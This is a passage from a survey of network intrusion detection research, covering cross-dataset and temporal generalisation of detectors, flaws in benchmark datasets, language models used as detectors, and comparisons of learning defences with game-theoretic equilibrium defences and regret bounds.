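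Classifiers often fail on a new network even when the attacks are similar. Campos trained classifiers on CIC-IDS2017 and tested them on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 (also called CIC-IDS2018), then did the reverse. The benchmarks come from the same institute and use largely the same attack tools.

Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, made a harder comparison between CIC-IDS2018 and UNSW-NB15, datasets that come from different institutions and share few attack types. They tested XGBoost and RoBERTa, a pretrained language model they fine-tuned to read each flow as text.

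| Study | Trained on | Tested on | Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campos | CIC-IDS2017 | CIC-IDS2018 | Random forest | 68.3% | 10.9% |
| Campos | CIC-IDS2017 | CIC-IDS2018 | XGBoost | 23.5% | 0.1% |
| Campos | CIC-IDS2018 | CIC-IDS2017 | Random forest | 40.1% | 8.5% |
| Campos | CIC-IDS2018 | CIC-IDS2017 | XGBoost | 29.5% | 20.9% |
| Atif and Ali | UNSW-NB15 | CIC-IDS2018 | XGBoost | 87.1% | 27.5% |
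| Atif and Ali | UNSW-NB15 | CIC-IDS2018 | RoBERTa | 87.1% | 77.6% |
| Atif and Ali | CIC-IDS2018 | UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Atif and Ali | CIC-IDS2018 | UNSW-NB15 | RoBERTa | 3.2% | 2.3% |

(The false-alarm rates for Campos's tests and for the last two rows follow from the published *balanced accuracy*, the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless events that raise no alarm.)

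When trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on CIC-IDS2018, XGBoost and RoBERTa both caught 87% of attacks, but RoBERTa also flagged more than three-quarters of harmless flows. XGBoost flagged 27.5% of them, which would still produce about 275,000 false alarms in the first section's network with a million events. When trained on CIC-IDS2018 and tested on UNSW-NB15, both detectors flagged attacks hardly more often than harmless traffic. Atif and Ali suspect, but did not test, that a classifier trained on the floods of traffic in CIC-IDS2018 learns to associate attacks with high volume and so misses the quieter ones in UNSW-NB15.

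Other studies also report that detectors perform worse when moved to a new network. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) cites drops of up to 30 points in class-averaged F1 between datasets from industrial devices. Fu and colleagues found that earlier detectors trained on one dataset lost 55 points on average when tested on others. These detectors still lost more than 34 points after fine-tuning on 5% of the new network's data. Fu and colleagues' own detector, which used unlabelled traffic from the new network, lost at most one point.

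### Training on earlier traffic and testing on later

Detectors' performance declines only slightly over a few days. When Zaro trained on the earliest 70% of each family's flows and tested on the rest, the tree-based classifiers still detected more than 99% of familiar attacks and the 1D-CNN detected 96%. False-alarm rates rose from the intended 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6%. Detection of families left out of training fell by 3 to 8 percentage points.

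Ten years makes a much larger difference. Schraven, Windmann and Niggemann (2025), in *MAWIFlow Benchmark*, used traffic from a link between Japan and the United States and tested every detector on January 2021:

| Training data | AUC, random forest | AUC, neural network |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| January 2011 | 0.61 | 0.79 |

Random forest trained on 2016 data did even worse, with an AUC of 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing, so the age of the data can't be the whole explanation. The labels are uncertain because they come from a combination of four older anomaly detectors. A lower score therefore means less agreement with those detectors, but not necessarily more missed attacks. AUC also doesn't show how many attacks each detector would catch at a tolerable false-alarm rate.

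Anomaly detectors also get worse over time, because normal activity changes. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) reports that a detector for an industrial control system, trained on data from 2015, performed much worse on data from later years as false alarms increased. Recalibrating it with 2017 data didn't solve the problem, but a new model trained on the 2017 data showed no similar shift in 2019.

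Retraining a classifier may not help for long. *DRIFT* (2026) studies detectors of the web addresses that malware generates to contact its operators. Detectors trained on 2017 data missed a growing share of the addresses from later years, and even those trained on 2023 data got worse within a year or two.

An average over all attacks can hide a decline on one type. In *Interpreting Manifolds and Graph Neural Embeddings from Internet of Things Traffic Flows* (2026), a detector's score for separating attacks from harmless traffic rose from 0.773 to 0.908 over three successive periods, while its score for recognising reconnaissance, the scouting that often precedes an attack, fell from 0.458 to 0.093.

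Regular updates also have risks. A detector may forget what it learned earlier. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) reports that this happened to OWAD, an adaptive detector, on a company network, where its F1 score fell to 15%. Attackers can also adapt to a learned detector or contaminate the data it learns from. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) points out that a defender who waits to measure a change before reacting is always behind an attacker who chooses when to make it.

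### Why benchmark scores mislead

One attack can produce thousands of nearly identical flows. Researchers usually split a dataset at random, which puts some of these flows in the training set and others in the test set, so much of the test data is nearly identical to the training data. *Shortcut in Generalization* (2026) describes the same problem at the packet level, where packets from a single flow end up in both sets.

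Campos compared random splits of the data with splits that held out one whole attack campaign at a time. On the original CIC-IDS2017 dataset, random splits gave an F1 score of 99.7%. With whole campaigns held out, the best classifier scored 59.6%, catching 47% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of about 3%.

Errors in the data explain much of that failure. On the corrected data, the same test gave an F1 score of 94.9%, a detection rate of 91% and a false-alarm rate of about 0.3%. Most held-out campaigns belonged to a family that was still in the training data, so this test is easier than Zaro's.

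*Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists the errors that users found in the two CIC benchmarks, including duplicated packets, inconsistent timestamps, wrong labels and wrongly constructed flows. *Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset* (2025) adds that the creators of CIC-IDS2017 implemented one of the DoS attacks incorrectly. The program that turned packets into flows also misinterpreted TCP, the protocol that manages most internet connections. Zaro still had to delete about 385,000 flows from the corrected release, 18% of the total, and nearly all of them were exact duplicates.

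A classifier can also learn accidents of how the researchers built the dataset. Every internet packet carries a time-to-live counter, whose starting value depends on the sender's operating system. In UNSW-NB15, different machines generated the harmless traffic and the attacks, so the counter can reveal which machine sent a packet and therefore whether it belongs to an attack. Atif and Ali removed suspicious features in stages:

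| Features removed | F1 on UNSW-NB15 | Detection rate on CIC-IDS2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Time-to-live | 99.7% | 3.4% |
| Time-to-live and packet lengths | 99.7% | 1.5% |
| These and three others | 99.7% | 87.1% |

The score on the original network did not predict which version would work on another network. Atif and Ali kept the last version because it did best on CIC-IDS2018, so their 87.1% is probably higher than a defender without labelled data from the new network could expect.

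Campos suspects a similar accident in CIC-IDS2018. Classifiers were fairly good at recognising cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants malicious code in a web page. But the evidence of that attack is in the text of the web request, which flow records leave out. The classifiers may have learned to recognise the timing or size of the traffic produced by the tool that simulated the attack.

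Some evaluations define new attacks poorly. *A Cross-Dataset based Zero-Day Intrusion Detection System* (2026) reports 99% accuracy on new attacks with a false-alarm rate of 2.2%, but it counted an event as a zero-day attack if its distance score was above a threshold. The result shows that the system can reproduce this rule, not that it can find new attacks.

### Large pretrained models as detectors

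The evidence is mixed on whether pretrained language models can recognise attacks missing from the defender's own data. They might, because they have learned from far more than that data. Atif and Ali describe a 2024 study by Bui, Boffa and colleagues in which a fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, beat the best of more than 50 conventional classifiers by about five percentage points on familiar attacks. On later traffic with new attacks, BERT's accuracy fell from 98% to 79%. Replacing it with the much larger Mistral-7B brought no improvement.

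Language models can also detect attacks from instructions, without fine-tuning. Rehman, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *From Flows to Words*, gave language models written descriptions of network flows from the UNSW-NB15 dataset. The models were unreliable when simply asked for a verdict. Adding instructions and hints about suspicious features helped, but accuracy fell as the test set grew to 2,000 flows.

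Logs from individual computers may suit language models better, because they contain commands and file names that the models can interpret. *HIDBench* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on such logs. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken. On two sets of logs from an exercise by DARPA, the US defence research agency, 84% and 78% of the items the models flagged were malicious on average. On noisier logs from a later exercise, the figures were 24% and 7%.

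High precision sometimes came with a low detection rate. On one collection, GPT-4.1 raised no false alarms, but its verdicts had a correlation of only 0.25 with the true labels. When attacks are rare and there are no false alarms, that correlation is roughly the square root of the detection rate, so the model found about 6% of the malicious items.

The test was also easier than continuous monitoring because Sun and colleagues used the known times of the attacks to select the logs, and added only an equal period of activity before and after each attack. On one collection of the noisier logs, GPT-4.1 had a false-alarm rate of 0.54%, which would mean about 5,400 false alarms per million harmless items.

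Results were better in a narrower setting. *Detecting Zero-Day Attacks in Digital Substations via In-Context Learning* (2025) trained transformers, the neural networks behind language models, on 700 kinds of attack on electricity substations. The models adapt to a new case from examples in their input, without further training. With as many examples as the input allowed, they reached at least 80% accuracy on every unseen attack and raised no false alarms. Substations are a favourable setting because their equipment exchanges a limited range of messages, and few office networks are as predictable.

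## Do defences that learn beat equilibrium defences?

A defence that learns can beat an equilibrium defence when the attacker plays badly, but an equilibrium defence with a correct model usually does better against an attacker who plays well. Most of the evidence comes from simulations. Few studies compare the two defences directly, and almost none of those report detection rates.

The classifiers in the previous section learned once, from a fixed set of attacks, and often missed new kinds of attack. A defence can instead keep learning while it runs, by trying different responses and recording how each turns out. It then doesn't need to know the attacker's payoffs, which are hard to estimate.

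### A learner that knows nothing about its opponent

*Game Theory with Learning for Cyber Security Monitoring* (Chung, 2015), a master's thesis that led to a 2016 conference paper, makes the most direct comparison of the two kinds of defence. It simulates intrusions based on real incidents at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Staff there received about 140 alerts a day, most of them false, and discovered at least half of the intrusions only after the damage was done.

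The simulated attacker gets in, downloads a file and runs it. The file may be well-known malware, rare malware, new malware or harmless software downloaded as cover. The defender recognises only the well-known malware, and the other downloads all look alike. At each step the defender either responds, which sends the attacker back to the start, or does nothing. Chung compared three defenders:

- The equilibrium defender knows the whole game, including the rewards and the chance that each attack succeeds. It calculates its strategy in advance by solving a *stochastic game*, which moves between states depending on what both players do.
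- The minimax Q-learning defender has limited information about the attacker. It learns the value of each pair of actions by experience, and plans for the attacker's most harmful reply.
- The naive Q-learning defender knows nothing about the attacker, not even which action the attacker took. It sees only its own rewards.

Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning. The defender keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each move it updates the estimate:

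new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, a) + α · (reward + γ · value of the next state)

Here α controls how quickly new experience replaces old, and γ, which Chung set at 0.9, is the weight given to future rewards. The naive learner values the next state by its own best action there, while the minimax learner uses the highest value it can guarantee whatever the attacker does.

Each defender faced four attackers. One acted at random, like an unskilled intruder running other people's scripts, one played the equilibrium, and the other two each used one of the two kinds of Q-learning. Chung measured the attacker's total reward. The equilibrium defender did best on average, and its results varied little between attackers. This fits the theory, because an equilibrium defence caps the expected loss in a zero-sum game. But the naive learner did better than the equilibrium defender against the random attacker,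 and better than the minimax learner overall. Chung presents the rewards only as shades on a heat map, so the size of these differences is unclear.

The earlier game with three machines, worth 6, 3 and 1, shows how a learner can gain against a random attacker. The equilibrium defence, which caps the average loss at 2 per attack, loses (2 + 2 + 1)/3, or about 1.67, against an attacker who picks machines at random. A learner would find that always watching the first machine reduces the loss to (0 + 3 + 1)/3, or about 1.33. However, an attacker who noticed this would switch to the second machine, raising the loss to 3.

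Chung's naive learner has the same weakness. It gives each of its actions a single value, so unless two values are equal, one action is always best. Against the equilibrium attacker, it settled on one action in each state, while the equilibrium defender split its choices 40% to 60% between two actions. An observant attacker might exploit such a predictable defence. Two of Chung's learning attackers could have found the weakness, but the defender's strategy was still changing while they learned. Chung didn't freeze the defender's strategy and then train an attacker against it, which Shah and colleagues did with their alert-inspection system.

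The simulation is also a poor test of false alarms. None of the attackers' final strategies included periods of inactivity, so the defender had little reason to hold back. Chung notes that the results could change with different rewards, which the thesis sets by expert judgment.

### Estimating the attack rate from the past

A simpler way to learn is to estimate how common attacks are and tune the detector to that figure. The defender picks the point on the ROC curve that minimises:

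expected cost = p · (1 − d) · (cost of a miss) + (1 − p) · f · (cost of a false alarm)

Here p is the share of events that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. This is the decision-theoretic approach, which treats p as fixed. Game theory allows p to change when attackers react to the new setting.

Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2003), in *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems*, compared decision theory and game theory mathematically and found that firms usually incur lower costs with game theory. With decision theory, they often make the detector too sensitive or not sensitive enough. The exception is when both approaches lead to similar settings, where decision theory may cost the same or less. A 2004 version, *Configuration of Detection Software*, covers fraud detection more generally and adds that this exception applies when the firm and the fraudster choose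 at the same time. In both versions, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan acknowledge that the game requires individual users' payoffs, which are hard to estimate, whereas decision theory requires only the probability of an attack.

Van Binsbergen and Marx (2007), in *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory*, objected that this comparison gives decision theory a needlessly naive forecast. They prove that if the attacker has a single best response to each defence, a defender can write those responses into an ordinary decision tree and get the same answer as from the game. They also argue that the 2004 paper's reasoning about the version where the firm moves first is incorrect. If they are right, the important difference is whether the defender's forecast changes with the defence. A defender who uses this kind of decision tree still has to know how the attacker will respond.

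Experience can partly replace knowledge of the attacker. Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Yue (2008), in *Decision-Theoretic and Game-Theoretic Approaches to IT Security Investment*, studied firms that estimate hackers' future effort from their past effort. The gap between the decision-theoretic and game-theoretic approaches shrinks over time, but how quickly it shrinks and how much the firm loses in the meantime depend on how the firm learns.

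A defender can learn the correct attack rate and still lose heavily if the attacker can predict what the defender will do with it. In the earlier monitoring game, monitoring costs 1 per period and a missed attack costs 25. Monitoring catches 80% of attacks, so it pays for itself when attacks come in more than 5% of periods. Suppose the defender monitors whenever the share of past periods with an attack is above 5%. An attacker who can work this out attacks only when the defender isn't monitoring. After each attack, the defender monitors for about 19 periods until the share falls back to 5%. The average loss per period is:

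(19 × 1 + 25) / 20 = 2.2

The defender correctly estimates the attack rate at 5%, which is also the equilibrium rate. But every attack succeeds, so the loss is well above the Nash equilibrium loss of 1.25.

### Tests against trained and real opponents

Shah and colleagues tested their learned defence against an attacker trained to beat it, and compared it with two simple rules derived from their game. Both rules call in extra help when the backlog exceeds a two-hour wait. The first calls in just enough to bring the wait back to two hours, and the second enough to bring it down to one. When the attacker had the same budget as the defender and could spend it at any time, the wait in the worst run exceeded three hours under either rule, but never with the learned defence. Even under the rules, it stayed below four hours, the level defined as unacceptable.

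Here learning beat rules that have a proven guarantee, but it was not compared with an equilibrium defence, because Shah and colleagues did not compute the minimax defence for the full game. They still consider the rules good candidates for use, because staff can understand them and may trust them more.

Some recent studies of learned defences don't include a game-theoretic defence for comparison. In one, *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained a defender to protect a simulated industrial plant with two water tanks. The defender sees only how much traffic passes between parts of the network, and it can reset machines but incurs a penalty for doing so. The best version tracks 500 possible states of the intrusion and updates them as traffic arrives. Its total penalty was close to that of a defender that could see everything the attacker did. Versions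 that used only the latest traffic reading, or the latest four, did worse.

The state-tracking defender had an important advantage because the model it uses to track states includes the attacker's strategy. Le and Stadler trained and tested it against the same three strategies. One attacker heads straight for the tanks, one explores first, and one avoids machines that the defender has recently reset. The results therefore show what a defender can do with a correct model of the attacker, and don't cover unfamiliar strategies.

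The best field evidence comes from wildlife protection, where rangers search large parks for poachers' snares. Researchers had predicted poachers' choices with behavioural game models similar to quantal response. *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* (Kar, Ford and colleagues, 2017) compared 41 models on two years of data from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. The paper's own system, INTERCEPT, combines decision trees fitted to past records and predicted attacks better than the behavioural game models.

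In a one-month field test, rangers using INTERCEPT found an elephant that poachers had killed. They also seized over a dozen snares, some of them made for elephants, before anyone could set them. The finds show that the forecasts were useful, but the field test didn't include a competing model. The larger comparison measured how well each model predicted poaching, not how well patrols based on it would work. Changing the patrols may change the poachers' behaviour, and a model that predicts past attacks well may not predict that response well.

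### Adding a game to a learning detector

In *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants*, Algikar, Fenu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a game can improve a detector that learns. A virtual power plant is a collection of small energy sources, such as solar panels and batteries, that one operator controls together. The operator makes small secret changes to the output of some devices and checks whether the expected voltage changes appear at others. If they don't, somebody may have tampered with the measurements or commands.

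The changes have to be large enough to stand out from normal fluctuations but small enough not to disturb the grid. One version of the defence learns their size by reinforcement learning alone. The other also receives a recommendation from a Bayesian Stackelberg game, based on the operator's current beliefs about the attacker's aggression, stealth, timing and type of attack. Algikar and colleagues tested both versions with two standard learning algorithms, TD3 and PPO, on simulated networks with 7 and 62 devices.

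The table gives the average F1 score over three types of attack: false measurements, altered commands and blocked data. The last column is for a detector that makes random changes and doesn't learn.

| Network and what changed during the test | TD3 | TD3 with game | PPO | PPO with game | Random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, attacker's behaviour | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Small, grid connections | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
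| Small, both | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Large, attacker's behaviour | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Large, grid connections | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Large, both | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.52 |

The game improved TD3 in all six tests and PPO in none. Algikar and colleagues conclude that their method consistently outperforms learning alone, but the PPO results contradict this. The scores also varied widely over the ten runs of each test. The improvement in TD3 is about three standard errors on the large network, which is fairly convincing, but little more than one standard error on the small network. The differences for PPO could easily be due to chance.

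It is also unclear why the game helped TD3. On the large network with a changing attacker, the game made the voltage signal only about 3% stronger relative to the noise (0.14 decibels), yet the F1 score rose by 0.18. The study did not test a defence that follows the game's recommendation without learning, so it can't show whether learning beats the equilibrium.

### What the comparisons measured

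These studies differ too much to combine their results.

| Study | Attacker | What the defenders knew | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chung | Simulated: random, equilibrium or learning | The whole game, limited information about the attacker, or only their own rewards | Attacker's total reward |
| Cavusoglu and Raghunathan | Strategic users in a mathematical model | Users' payoffs (game theory) or the probability of an attack (decision theory) | Firm's costs |
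| Shah and colleagues | A program trained to build up a backlog | Current backlog, time left and remaining extra inspections | Waiting time for alerts |
| Le and Stadler | Three scripted strategies | Traffic counts, with or without a model of the attacker | Damage plus the cost of resets |
| Kar and colleagues | Real poachers | Records from past patrols | Accuracy of predictions, and finds in the field |
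| Algikar and colleagues | Simulated, with changing behaviour | Voltages, with or without a game based on beliefs about the attacker | F1 score for naming the type of attack |

Only Algikar and colleagues report detection rates for intrusions, and they do so only in charts. Their F1 scores don't cover harmless periods, so they don't measure false alarms.

Other studies report detection more fully but don't compare learning defences with equilibrium defences. Hammar and colleagues measured how much attacker traffic their learning defence blocked, but compared that defence with fixed settings of Snort. Grana and colleagues plotted ROC curves for two detectors, neither of which solves a game or learns while it runs.

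### What regret guarantees

Regret measures how much more a learning defender loses than the best fixed defence, chosen in hindsight, would have lost. The defender who monitored for 19 periods after each attack lost 2.2 per period. A defender who always monitored, or one who never did, would have lost 1.25 per period against the same attacks, so the regret was 0.95 per period.

The defender can avoid such a large regret by choosing at random and changing the probabilities gradually. In a standard method called *Hedge*, each possible configuration of the detector starts with the same weight. The defender picks a configuration with probability proportional to its weight, then updates every weight at the end of the round:

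new weight = old weight × e^(−η · loss)

The number η sets how fast the defender learns. If every loss is between 0 and 1, there are N configurations and T rounds, and the defender chooses η well, then:

expected regret ≤ √(T · ln N / 2)

With ten configurations and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 107, or 0.011 per round. The best η is about 0.043, so a configuration that suffers the maximum loss in one round loses about 4% of its weight. With only 100 rounds, the bound rises to about 0.107 per round. Playing 10,000 rounds takes about a week if each round lasts a minute, and 27 years if each lasts a day.

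The bound requires no model of the attacker. It holds even if the attacker knows the method and has seen every past choice, provided the attacker can't see the next random draw.

In a zero-sum game, this means learning can do almost as well as playing the equilibrium strategy. Whatever mix of attacks the attacker has used, some fixed configuration would have lost no more than the value of the game on average. The learner therefore loses at most 0.011 per round more than that value, and it can do much better against a careless attacker. An equilibrium defender's expected loss is no higher than the value from the first round, but that defender has to know the game.

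Outside zero-sum games, low regret can be a poor goal. In the monitoring game, at the equilibrium attack rate of 5%, a defender loses 1.25 per period whether they always monitor or never monitor. A defender who also loses 1.25 has no regret. Yet a defender who committed to monitoring slightly more than 25% of the time would deter a rational attacker and lose only about 0.25. Regret compares defences against the attacks that actually happened, so it doesn't account for attacks that another defence would have prevented.

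### When a missed intrusion leaves no record

The bound of 107 assumes that after each round the defender learns how every configuration would have performed. A missed intrusion gives the defender no such feedback, because a quiet round looks the same whether nobody attacked or the attack went unnoticed.

In the monitoring game, suppose again that the defender monitors only when the recorded attack rate is above 5%, and that the attacker strikes only when the defender isn't monitoring. This time the defender never finds out about missed attacks. The recorded rate stays at zero, so the defender never monitors and the loss is 25 in every period.

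To avoid this, the defender has to monitor some periods at random even when monitoring seems unnecessary. The attack rate is then roughly:

attack rate ≈ detected attacks / (monitored periods × detection rate while monitoring)

If the defender monitors 5% of periods at random and the attacker attacks in all of them, the defender should detect about four attacks in 100 periods. The extra monitoring costs only 0.05 per period. But the estimate assumes that the defender detects 80% of attacks in monitored periods and that the attacker can't predict which periods those will be.

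The table shows how the regret bound depends on feedback, with ten configurations and 10,000 rounds. An audit is an investigation that shows what every configuration would have caught or missed.

| What the defender learns | Bound on regret | Per round |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of every configuration, every round | 107 | 0.011 |
| Loss of the chosen configuration only | 679 | 0.068 |
| Loss of every configuration, in about 1,000 randomly audited rounds | 679 | 0.068 |
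| Loss of every configuration, in about 100 randomly audited rounds | 2,146 | 0.215 |

The second row uses √(2·T·N·ln N), and the last two use T·√(2·ln N / m), where m is the expected number of audits. The last two rows do not include the cost of the audits.

A defender who can't run audits can still compare configurations if every missed attack does the same damage and staff can tell real alarms from false ones. The total number of attacks in a round doesn't depend on which configuration the defender draws for that round, so a configuration that catches more attacks also misses fewer. The defender can score each configuration by the attacks it catches, minus the cost of its false alarms, and get a bound of the same order as the one in the second row.

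But an attack that none of the ten configurations can detect adds the same loss to all of them, so it leaves the regret unchanged however much damage it does. The comparison also fails if a missed intruder stays in the network, because the configuration chosen in one round then affects the losses in later rounds.

Poaching data have a similar problem. Gholami, McCarthy and colleagues write in *Adversary models account for imperfect crime data* that records of patrols that found no crime may be wrong or uncertain. Rangers can walk past a hidden snare. If a model then treats the area as safe, fewer patrols may be sent there, making the mistake harder to discover.

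### Starting from the equilibrium

In *Combining Game Theory and Learning for Dynamic Network Defense Strategies*, Bošanský and Kiekintveld argue for combining the two approaches, with the defender starting from an equilibrium strategy and moving away from it as evidence about the attacker accumulates. Game theory works well when the defender knows what is uncertain and can assign probabilities to it, but not when the attacker has an exploit missing from the model. Learning can adapt to surprises, but most learning methods ignore that the opponent is also adapting. Their position paper has no experiments, though they mention preliminary work on border security and say that much more is needed for computer networks.

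The game with three machines shows what the defender risks by moving away from the equilibrium. Let ε be how far the defender has moved, from 0 for the equilibrium to 1 for always watching the most valuable machine. The expected losses per attack are:

against a random attacker: (5 − ε)/3

against the most harmful attack: 2 + ε

Moving a quarter of the way reduces the defender's loss by about 0.08 if the attacker is random but can increase it by 0.25 if the attacker exploits the change. The move is worthwhile on average only if the defender is more than 75% sure that the attacker is random. A defender who is that sure but wants to limit the damage from a mistake can set a maximum for ε.

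An attacker could pretend to attack at random at first and then exploit the defender's response. The defender can guard against this by risking only what the attacker's mistakes have already saved. Under the equilibrium defence, the defender loses 1 instead of 2 when the least valuable machine is attacked. Watching the most valuable machine with certainty raises the worst expected loss to 3 for that round, so each saving of 1 offsets the extra risk of one such round. The defender's average expected loss then stays at or below 2 even if the attacker was pretending.

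Shah and colleagues combined learning with game theory differently. They retrained their alert-inspection system using a procedure based on the *double oracle* method, in which each player repeatedly adds a best response to the opponent's current strategy. In a finite zero-sum game with exact best responses, this process ends in an equilibrium. They used reinforcement learning to find approximate best responses, and stopped when a newly trained attacker could no longer do serious harm. This doesn't prove the final defence is an equilibrium, because training may have missed a better attack.

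In the virtual power plant, Algikar and colleagues keep the learner close to the game's recommendation by subtracting a penalty from its reward:

penalty = λ · (distance from the recommendation)²

Suppose that moving away from the game's recommendation can improve the rest of the reward by at most L per unit of distance, and that the penalty for moving is λ times the distance squared. Beyond a distance of L/λ, the penalty exceeds any possible gain, so the learner never moves further than that. With L = 2 and λ = 10, it stays within 0.2 of the recommendation. A larger λ keeps the defence closer to the recommendation but limits how much it can change through learning.

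Algikar and colleagues also prove a limit on the gap between the defender's payoff and that of a defender who knows the attacker's profile. The limit is the sum of L²/λ and a term that grows with the defender's uncertainty about the attacker. The proof assumes that the learner has found the best action for its reward, which training may not achieve. It also averages over attackers drawn from the defender's belief, so if the defender is confident but wrong about the attacker, the calculated limit can be small even though the real loss is large.
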